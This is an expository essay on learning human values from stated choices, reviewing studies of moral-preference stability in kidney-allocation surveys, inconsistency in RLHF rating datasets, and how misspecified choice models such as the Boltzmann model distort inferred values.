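A 2015 study tested philosophers on the trolley problem and a version of the disease problem. Order and wording affected them no less than other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about different ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

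This experiment might have revealed a concealed preference, but it didn't, at least for these dilemmas. The delay was short, and a longer discussion might have worked better. Still, researchers can't assume that asking experts, or asking people to reflect for a moment, will provide a neutral frame for moral questions.

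## When a repeated question gets a different answer, is it noise, a change of mind or the lack of a view?

People can give different answers to the same question at different times. A participant who chose patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday may have a stable preference that her answers don't always match. She may have changed her mind, or she may never have had a view about these two patients. The Boltzmann model treats all three cases as noise around a fixed utility gap.

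### Asking the same six questions for two weeks

Keswani and colleagues invited people to five sessions, on average about two days apart. In each session, participants made 60 choices, each between two kidney patients described by eight features, such as dependents, years of life to gain, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session.

The researchers graded these six by how many trade-offs they involved. In the easiest two, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, each patient had two features in his favour and the other four were equal. For example, one patient didn't drink and had no criminal record, while the other had three children and a healthier weight. In the hardest two, all eight features differed, with four favouring each patient.

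Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question, which is the range mentioned in the first section. The rate was lowest for the two easiest questions. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, so the rates could be higher in a less committed group.

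This measure also makes people look more consistent than they are. If someone gives her usual answer 80 percent of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If she tossed a coin for each of six answers, she would appear to depart from her usual answer only 34 percent of the time on average, because whichever patient she happened to pick more often would count as her usual choice. An average departure rate of 20 percent could therefore mean that everyone occasionally changes their answer, or that more than half of the participants answer at random and the rest never change their answers.

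*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on this from two smaller studies with up to ten sessions each. The analysis covered the 19 and 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions. In the second study, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time on three comparisons that divided opinion, and 1 percent of the time or less on three with an obvious answer. On each divisive comparison, only eight or nine people gave their usual answer less than 70 percent of the time, as someone tossing a coin usually would over that many repeats. About half gave it between 70 and 100 percent of the time. So most of the instability seems to come from people who lean one way but sometimes choose the other, although someone who changed her mind partway through would also fall in this range.

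### Findings that fit a noise model

The Boltzmann model predicts that answers change more often when the utility gap is small. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and scaled the weights so that their overall size was the same for everyone. They then used the weights to calculate each person's utility gap between the two patients in each repeated comparison. On the divisive comparisons, people's answers were less stable when the gap was smaller (r = 0.43 between stability and the gap).

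Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern, but their result is harder to interpret because they didn't scale the weights. They measured β times the gap, and someone who answers erratically gets a low β on every question. Part of their result may therefore only restate that some people answer less consistently than others. Their finding that people changed least on the easiest comparisons doesn't have this problem.

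Carelessness doesn't explain much of the instability. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. On the divisive comparisons, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, a median of 8 seconds rather than 6. We would expect this if they found the choice close, but not if they were guessing in a hurry.

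### Findings that don't

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions. The correlation was weak but statistically significant (−0.12, p < 0.001). If answers varied only because of noise, agreement would not depend on the time between sessions.

The half of participants with more stable answers also moved towards simpler rules over time, relying increasingly on the feature they already cared about most. A noise model does not explain why people would drift in that direction.

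Other evidence for change is less convincing. The 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable seemed to keep revising how much each feature mattered, because the total change in their fitted models rose strongly from session to session (r = 0.74). But the researchers calculated this total by adding up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it could only rise. With just 60 answers per session, estimation error would make it rise even for someone whose values never changed.

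Boerstler and colleagues compared real people with a simulated person who applied one fixed rule without error. In the second study, models fitted to two sessions of the simulated person agreed on 89 percent of all possible comparisons, compared with 80 percent for two sessions of the same real person and 73 percent for two different people. The researchers took the difference between 89 and 80 percent as evidence that people change their decision rule. However, someone with fixed values and ordinary noise would also score below 89 percent. A better baseline would be a simulated person with enough noise to change its answers to repeated questions as often as real people do.

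Unstable people were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry neural network on each person's own answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. This doesn't show that the network learned the wrong values, because if someone gives her usual answer 80 percent of the time, no model given only the question can predict her answers correctly more often than that. But in three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also became more common as time passed since training, which noise alone wouldn't cause.

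The order of the answers could help distinguish noise from a change of mind. Suppose a participant sees the same comparison twice in each of five sessions and picks A six times and B four times. She could have answered AA, AA, AA, BB, BB, or she could have answered AB, AA, BA, BA, AB. Both count as 60 percent stable. If every answer had the same chance of being A, only 2 of the 210 possible orders would show a single clean switch, so such a switch suggests a change of mind. For a whole group, researchers could compare how often people change their answers within a session and between sessions. A change of mind should mostly show up between sessions, though people may also be more consistent within a session because they remember what they just said.

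### Inconsistent ratings of chatbots

To support their view that some answers in RLHF data reflect no underlying preference, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people, who talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people, who each scored how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

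Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms came from a study that repeated questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Two prompts counted as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. The researchers called a person's two ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. They found inconsistent ratings in 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

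But two prompts can have similar embeddings without meaning the same thing. The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms involve only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves decided that four of the seven differed in how harmful they were. One prompt, for instance, asks how a school records students' grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. The paper's appendix makes it possible to work out roughly what the 240 "inconsistent" cases were:

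| What the rater did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Scored two equivalent prompts more than 15 points apart | 82 |
| Scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher | 106 |
| Scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points lower | 31 |
| Other cases, presumably exactly 15 points apart | 21 |

The largest group consists of people who noticed a real difference and scored it in the expected direction.

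Even the "equivalent" prompts may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They allowed up to two versions of the same request in the final set, so two similar prompts could be versions meant to differ in harm. In one pair labelled equivalent, both prompts ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. Their average scores were 80 and 65, and one person scored them 100 and 0. Such a large difference is hard to defend, but nobody rated the same prompt twice, so we can't tell how much of it came from the wording and how much from noise.

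The PRISM figure is uncertain too. In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold and found that 55 percent were inconsistent. Most participants had only about six conversations, so this larger pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

### Forty-four identical repeats

In the 44 strongest cases, a PRISM participant gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt. One person wrote "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

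Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning judgments that people put together on the spot. They attributed another four to misunderstanding or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. In one example of a constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She could have seen the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

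The researchers based the classification on what the conversations were about. If they couldn't see why anyone would have a preference about an exchange, they usually called the ratings non-attitudes. They put all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk in that group. The figure of 25 therefore reflects the topics of the conversations more than what the raters were thinking. And because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed, we can't use the 44 to estimate how often people score an identical answer the same way.

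Some of the repeated answers may have been rated at the same time. After the first message in a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same chatbot at each turn. A chatbot may well answer "thank you" the same way twice, so a participant could have seen two identical answers side by side. She might then have picked a favourite because she thought she was supposed to, or moved only one slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which would make sense if the sliders started there and some were left untouched.

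### Do inconsistent raters judge harm more leniently?

The first section mentioned that less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was strong, at −0.65. However, the measure of inconsistency behind these figures doesn't use repeated or even similar prompts. For each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

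(variance of a person's scores within the theme) / (variance expected if her scores were grouped at random).

Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 20 to every prompt about money. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so she counts as perfectly consistent. Another rater gives 90 to dangerous requests and 20 to innocent ones, whatever the theme. Her scores vary about as much within a theme as within a random group of prompts, so her ratio is about 1 and she counts as very inconsistent, though she may never change her mind and is arguably the more careful rater. The first rater also gives high scores to innocent questions about alarming topics, which raises her average in a dataset full of such topics. The correlation between consistency and high scores could therefore appear even if no rater ever changed their mind.

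Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five raters and compare the verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels included only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half. Seventeen is 11 percent of the 150 prompts, while 17 and 11 together make about 18.7 percent, so the reported 18.6 percent may combine the two results.

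We would need to know how many verdicts flip when researchers remove half of the raters at random. Quite a few could, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters improves a reward model. For now, a developer who used this filter would mostly replace lenient judgments with strict ones.

### Indifference and having no view

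We can't tell from these datasets how common non-attitudes are in RLHF, but there is older evidence that they exist. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues, people's answers to a question were only weakly related to their answers to the same question at another time.

Suppose a participant has no view about patients A and B and picks at random. Her log-odds are zero, so a learner using the Boltzmann model infers that β times the utility gap is zero and that the patients are equally good. A participant who thinks carefully and decides that they are equally deserving would produce the same data.

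The difference between indifference and having no view matters when the learner has to act. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two ways of allocating kidneys, and one is cheaper. If people consider both equally good, the hospital can pick the cheaper one without going against anyone's values. If people split evenly because they have no view, their answers don't support that choice. The hospital could explain the options and ask again, consult patients or doctors, or choose whichever policy is easier to reverse. Even indifference doesn't settle everything because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients will still care which of them is chosen.

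Improving one of the options can help distinguish indifference from the lack of a view. If a participant finds A and B equally good, then giving B two more years of life should make her choose B. If she has no idea how to weigh children against years, she may keep switching between them. This test isn't decisive, because someone with a real preference but noisy choices (a low β) would also keep switching.

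Researchers could also ask people directly by adding separate buttons for "equally good" and "I have no view". Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Some people might press "I have no view" to save effort, so researchers should check whether those who press it give less consistent answers when the question is repeated and they have to choose.

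### Varying answers on purpose

Some people seem to give different answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in most experiments. Others came in a row, and they told participants in advance that these questions would repeat. A large majority varied their answers in both conditions, and people who varied more in one also tended to vary more in the other.

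When the repetitions come in a row, forgetting or a change of mood can hardly explain the variation. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) interprets it as deliberate, and cites another experiment in which many people chose a lottery between two outcomes over picking one themselves. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the main finding with choices between gambles. Neither task difficulty nor mental load explained the variation. People varied their answers more when prominent features of the gambles, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, favored different options.

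Both patients in the kidney survey have strong claims, so a participant might think it fairest to give each of them a chance. She could express this by choosing A half the time and B the other half. A Boltzmann model would again infer indifference, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing either patient outright. No utilities for A and B can represent this preference, because the expected utility of a coin toss between them is never higher than the utility of the better one. The survey could offer the coin toss as a third option, and the model could assign it a separate utility. If she then chose the coin toss every time, her answers would be stable.

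This application is an extrapolation, because most of the evidence comes from choices about money and personal outcomes. It also seems less likely to apply to people who answer the same moral question several days apart and may not notice the repetition.

### Are unfamiliar cases less stable?

The first section suggested that answers are likely to be least stable for cases that nobody has faced, such as a treatment that gives a 65-year-old another sixty years. There is little direct evidence for this.

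The closest evidence comes from dilemmas in which sacrificing some people would save others. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment when they answered again. This is no higher than for the kidney questions, since a participant who departs from her usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time would give different answers on two occasions 11 to 32 percent of the time. However, the trolley problem is famous, so some participants may have seen dilemmas like these before.

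Participants in the kidney studies almost never changed their answers when one patient clearly had the stronger case, though presumably few had allocated a kidney before. Some of the largest swings in PRISM, by contrast, came from greetings, which are very familiar. These findings suggest that a case isn't unstable just because it is new. How closely matched the options are may matter more, and so may whether people have any reason to care about the answer.

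Assuming the same about cases much stranger than a trolley problem would be a further step. To test this, researchers could keep the trade-off the same and vary how far-fetched the story is. One group would compare a patient who gains ten years from an ordinary transplant with one who gains fifteen, and another group would compare a patient who gains forty years from an imaginary treatment with one who gains sixty. Both groups would answer again a week later.

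Stable answers wouldn't prove that people have a view, either, because the same question may bring the same considerations to mind each time. As the previous section described, order and wording affected philosophers' judgments of such dilemmas even when they said their opinions were stable. To test whether people have a view on far-fetched cases, researchers would have to vary the wording as well as repeat the question.

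### The earlier answer, the later one or neither

If a participant's answers differ only because of noise, the learner should use all of them, because discarding the first half would double the variance of its estimate. If she changed her mind halfway through, using all of them would average her old view with her new one. Keswani and colleagues mention a training method that gives more weight to recent choices. It would suit someone who had changed her mind for good reasons, but if she had instead grown tired, it would give more weight to the answers she gave while tired.

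The drift towards simpler rules may mean that people worked out over several sessions what really mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Or they may have started to look at only one or two features to get through the survey, in which case the earlier answers are better. In a questionnaire after the last session, the people with stable answers tended to say that more features mattered to them than their choices reflected (p = 0.05 for the difference between groups). This is weak evidence that some of them were taking a shortcut, though people may also like to think that they consider everything.

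Which answer should count also depends on why the designers asked raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, or have authority as representatives of the public. If raters only extend the designers' judgment, the designers can keep whichever answer they agree with. If the answers are evidence, both count, but the one given under better conditions should count for more. If raters have authority, the learner should probably use the last answer they stand by, as with a vote that people can change until the polls close, and treat the lack of a view as an abstention.

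To find out whether a participant stands by her later answer, researchers could show her that it clashes with the earlier one and ask why. Keswani and colleagues also think that learners need people's reasons as well as their choices. Researchers can check her reason against her other answers. If she says she has decided that having children shouldn't count, she should have stopped favouring parents in the rest of that session too. If she changed her answer only for this pair, a lapse or a close call is more likely. If she can't explain either answer and would be happy to let someone else decide, the learner shouldn't rely on either answer.

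## How wrong do the learned values become when the choice model is wrong?

A value learner needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how people's values lead to their answers. No choice model is exactly right, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong one causes in the learned values. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the values, researchers can improve the learner by gradually improving the model. Otherwise, a model that describes people very well could still give badly wrong values.

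### Behaviour alone fits any values

In the worst case, the error has no limit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases, lapses and false beliefs. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

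Even if the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour. This is because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour no matter which reward function it receives.

Suppose a participant in the kidney survey always picks the patient who would gain more years. Each row of this table predicts her choices perfectly:

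| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Saving years of life | She picks the option she values more |
| Wasting years of life | She picks the option she values less |
| Nothing | She picks the patient with more years out of habit |
| Doing exactly what she in fact does | She picks the option she values more |

This is worse than not knowing the units of utility, because changing the units never changes which option is better. A well-chosen question helped with the tank pictures, but it would not help here, because the learner already knows the answer to every question. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a system does for the person, her behaviour fits some reward function under which the system's choices are at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

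Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the second row is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The last two rows are simpler still, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a real person would also have to record how strong each of her biases is, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point without proving it. But even if it is false, preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

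Yet people guess each other's values all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which aren't learned from observing behaviour. They hope a few modest ones would let a learner infer the rest from data. For example, we could assume that people usually pick what they value more when the difference is large and easy to see. This rules out the second and third rows of the table, but we still couldn't tell whether a slight lean towards parents is a bias or a value.

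Looking inside the decision process might help. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to stay in the game against Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want to win money and be judging by her cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. These opposite motives lead to the same decision. If we could see whether she was working out the odds from the cards or reading Bob's behaviour, we could tell which motive she had. However, we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

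### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

The Boltzmann model contains a normative assumption, since a positive β means that people choose better options more often. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how false the rest of the model can be before a learner gets the values wrong. Their analysis covers sequential decisions and assumes that the learner has unlimited data.

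If the learner only needs to find the best course of action, the choice model can be wrong in many ways. Skalse and Abate prove that learning still succeeds whenever people take every available action at least occasionally and take the best one more often than any other. The pattern of their mistakes doesn't otherwise matter. The guarantee fails if the best action isn't the one people take most often.

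But if the learner has to rank all possible courses of action, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β. Suppose patients A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and people choose A half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 will put A 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) above both B and C, so it correctly prefers A. But suppose A's kidney may turn out not to match, so that the hospital has to choose between treating B for certain and a plan with an even chance of treating A or C. The true utilities are 0.9 for B and 0.5 for the plan. The learned ones are 0 and 0.35, so the learner would wrongly choose the plan. A wrong β never causes such a reversal because it multiplies all the utility gaps by the same number.

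The first of these results offers limited reassurance for surveys because it assumes that the model can reproduce the observed choices exactly. In Skalse and Abate's setting, the model always can, because the learner may give each action a separate reward in each situation. The Bradley–Terry model, however, has to give a patient the same utility in every pair, which is why it could reverse a ranking in Xing's example even though most people chose correctly. The result also doesn't rule out errors when a decoy or a default leads most people to choose the worse option.

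Skalse and Abate found that the model tolerates no error about how much people discount the future. Suppose that, apart from the delay, a patient values a treatment available next year twice as much as one available today. She counts anything a year away at half its value, so she picks each treatment equally often. A learner that assumes a 10 percent discount will infer that she values the later treatment 1.11 times as much. If it then plans for her using that discount, it will rate the treatments equally, although her actual values would favour the later one by 1.8 to 1 at the same discount. The same problem arises if the learner is wrong about what people expect their actions to lead to.

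These theorems cover only whether the learner gets exactly the right answer. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong discount to give slightly wrong values, but they leave the size of the error to later work.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the size of the error, and they start with a pessimistic result. Whenever people choose from a continuous range, a model can be as close to their real behaviour as we like and still lead to an error of more than half the largest possible one. (They measure error by the squared distance between the true and the learned parameters.)

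In a one-choice example of their construction, an official decides what share of a budget to spend on transplants, and the learner sees her choose 100 percent. It infers that she values high spending. In fact she values low spending but hugely overrates an extremely narrow band of shares next to 100 percent. The band is so narrow that her choices would almost always look like those of an ordinary person who prefers low spending. The learner's model of how she chooses is therefore nearly perfect, even though it infers the opposite of what she values.

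This can happen only if the quirk falls exactly where the learner happened to observe the official's choices, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely. More choices from the same official would also reveal the problem, because most would be low.

They also prove a more hopeful theorem. Under two conditions,

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones, and it is zero if they match. The number c comes from the second condition. The conditions are:

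- A learner with the correct model would find a single best-fitting set of values. This sets aside the problem of values that no data could separate.
- The logarithm of each answer's probability, plotted against the values, curves downwards everywhere by at least c, both in the model and in real people. As a result, if raising a patient's utility has begun to make an answer less likely, raising it further can't make the answer more likely again.

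The earlier survey that always listed patient A first meets both conditions. The true utility gap was 0.3, β was 2, and listing A first raised its share from 65 to 73 percent. The divergence between the shares is 0.0167. If we know that the gap lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.305. With unlimited data, the error is then at most √(2 × 0.0167 / 0.305), or 0.33, and the actual error was 0.2.

An error of this size can still reverse a decision. If B had been better than A by 0.1, the same error would have made A look better by 0.1. The theorem also limits only the error in the values, not the harm from acting on them. Hong and colleagues point out that in some new environments, a small disagreement about values would lead to a large difference in results.

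The second condition usually holds when utilities are weighted sums of features, as long as the weights stay within limits. It generally fails for the parameters of neural networks, including the reward models that developers train for chatbots. Hong and colleagues also give a simple maze in which it fails, because going up is best when a certain reward is small or large but not in between.

For impatient people, they prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result, since the learned values can be imperfect but still close to correct. But the bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.98 in the model but 0.9 in reality, it allows a divergence of 160, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

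Their experiments were more encouraging than this limit. In simulated mazes and a game in which players land a spacecraft, the error in the learned values was always small when the divergence was small. They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were experts could misjudge where they were trying to land. As more of the imitation was mixed into the learner's model, the error in the learned values shrank. However, this mixing moved the model in a straight line from the wrong description of the players to the right one. Research in practice might correct one bias but leave another that had been offsetting it, so the error could grow.

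### Simulated people with known biases

Researchers can't check inferred values against a real person's true values, so they have often tested learners on simulated people. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gave simulated people one bias at a time, such as short-sightedness, optimism or loss aversion, and had them act in small random environments, in a maze and in a driving task.

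When the learner assumed the Boltzmann model instead of the true bias, its beliefs about the person's values could become worse than before it saw any behaviour. In the maze, for instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one, and grows more certain with each step she takes.

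In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. A learner that correctly assumed the person was short-sighted also did better, even with the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

A bias can even make people's values easier to infer, if the learner's model accounts for it. In the driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her values were, so the learner could infer almost nothing about them from her driving. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, so her driving gave the learner half of the information it needed to tell which of four sets of values she had. Noise can help for a similar reason, since someone who always picks the better patient never shows how strongly she prefers him.

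A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate β from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) did this by giving people a goal and measuring how consistently they pursued it, then used the estimated β to infer unknown goals. In simulations, the fitted β led to better decisions than a default of 1 when people were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moments of an experience, but it made no difference when they were optimistic. The fitted model often did much worse than one given the true bias.

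They also ran a study in which seven people steered through a maze with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved the results for steering, which was hard, and didn't worsen them for the comparisons, which people found easy. But this kind of calibration requires a goal that researchers can assign. In the kidney survey, researchers can't tell a participant what to value and then assume she will be equally consistent about her own values.

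If researchers can't measure β, Ghosal and colleagues advise setting it too low rather than too high. Suppose the learner starts with equal probability on A being better by 1 and B being better by 1. B is better, but the participant picks A by mistake. That answer shifts the learner's odds to 2.7 to 1 in favour of A if β is set to 1, which a few more answers can correct, but to 148 to 1 if β is set to 5.

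### Why one β can't repair a bias

Fitting β doesn't remove a shift, because using a different positive β only multiplies all the inferred value gaps by the same factor and can't change which option ranks higher.

Suppose the survey always lists the better patient second, which shifts the log-odds against him by 1, and suppose the true slope is 1:

| True gap | Log-odds of the better patient | Gap inferred with β = 1 | Gap inferred with β = 0.5 |
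|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the researchers calibrated β on questions like the one in the first row, they would choose 0.5. This would increase the error in the second row, where the learner would put the wrong patient ahead by 1 instead of 0.5.

A low β is therefore safe only if something limits the size of the utilities. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the learner chose from a fixed list of possible values, so a low β made its inferences more cautious. A learner that can assign any utilities will make them larger to offset the low β.

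### Lowering β for suspect answers

Horter and colleagues get around this problem by giving each answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and the formula is

β = logistic(k × (θ − D)),

where logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In their main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so the formula worked almost like a switch. An answer with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets a β of 0.05.

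Because β now depends on which answer the person chose, the learned rewards can favor the minority's answer. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer. When the two answers have equal rewards, each label raises the reward of its chosen answer relative to the other in proportion to the label's β. The correct answer therefore ends up with the higher reward if its label's β is more than three times that of each biased label, and with the values above it is 20 times as large.

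If β depended only on the question, all four labels would have the same β and the majority would always win. Horter and colleagues tested this on 205 questions and kept 21 of them for the final test. A chatbot trained with a fixed β answered correctly 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent when β depended only on the question and 54.6 percent when β depended on the chosen answer.

Their larger test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. Simulated raters labelled the questions, choosing the biased answer a fixed share of the time, usually three times out of four. The language model answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time before this training.

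| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with fixed β | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gain depended on how well the judging model could recognise each bias. For the 21 biases it judged correctly more than 85 percent of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four where its accuracy was close to chance, the share rose by one point at most. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the judge systematically got wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They chose k and θ by how well the results separated correct answers from biased ones, so the method worked where someone already knew the correct answers.

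With an adjusted β, the formula is also no longer a model of how people choose. If the correct answer is better by 1, the formula gives probabilities of 72 percent for the correct answer and 49 percent for the biased one, which add up to 121 percent. It is better understood as a rule for weighting evidence, and the guarantees from Skalse and Abate and from Hong and colleagues don't cover it.

The weights come from the judge's view of what counts as a bias, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Suppose three-quarters of participants favour the parent of three for a kidney, and the judge considers this a sentimental mistake. The learner would then conclude that people prefer the patient with more years to gain. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have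 found that people choose less rationally. That defence doesn't cover the kidney survey, because no experiment has established how much a child should count.

### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

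There are at least two sensible ways to compare paths. Partial return is the total points earned on a path, and regret is how far the path falls short of the best possible play. Suppose each move loses a point and a coin earns one. Two paths are each three moves long and start ten moves from the destination. One picks up a coin but ends 13 moves away, and the other picks up nothing but ends seven moves away. The first has the higher partial return, −2 compared with −3, but the second has less regret because it wastes no moves. If people judge by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it may conclude that they dislike coins.

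Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to one measure or the other:

| Intervention | Did answers fit the intended measure better? | Did the learned values improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's partial return or regret (124 people, including controls) | Yes, for both | Yes, for both, with nearly every amount of data |
| Teaching people to calculate one of them (10 people per group) | Yes, for both | Only for regret |
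| Rewording the question | Only for some measures in some settings | – |

The first method is a proof of concept, since researchers who could calculate these numbers would already know the values they wanted to learn. Training is more practical, but the skill didn't transfer well. When people trained in the delivery game and then judged paths in a spaceship game, only the answers of those trained on partial return shifted towards the measure they had been taught. Calculating regret may have tired people out, as those participants reported more trouble focusing. Untrained people's answers were also close to the regret measure to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

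In most chatbot training, people judge single answers, for which these measures make the same predictions. The researchers expect their methods to matter more when people judge long tasks with many steps.

The researchers stress that they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. The two are easy to separate in the game, where the researchers assigned the points, but not in the kidney survey. Suppose the researchers taught participants to give each patient points for children and years of life and add them up. The answers would probably fit a weighted sum much better. But some participants may have thought that children should only break ties, or shouldn't count at all. If so, the training would have taught them a different view, and the researchers couldn't tell this from the better fit.

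Some interventions carry less of this risk than others. Explaining patient E's antibody result in plain words gives people a fact they need and leaves the decision to them. Teaching them a formula settles part of the question for them. Displaying a total next to each patient falls in between, because people may take it as a hint about what matters even if nobody tells them to use it.

Researchers could check for this by training two random groups to follow different rules and fitting each group's answers with the matching model. If the training changes only how people express their values, both groups should yield the same utilities. The delivery game came close to such a test. Both groups learned the same points and followed their assigned measure more closely than untrained people did, but the learner recovered good values from only one group. So answers that fit the assumed model better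 don't guarantee better learned values, even when the training doesn't change people's goals. In a survey about kidneys, a difference between the groups could also mean that the training had changed what people wanted, and the researchers would have no list of points to check against.
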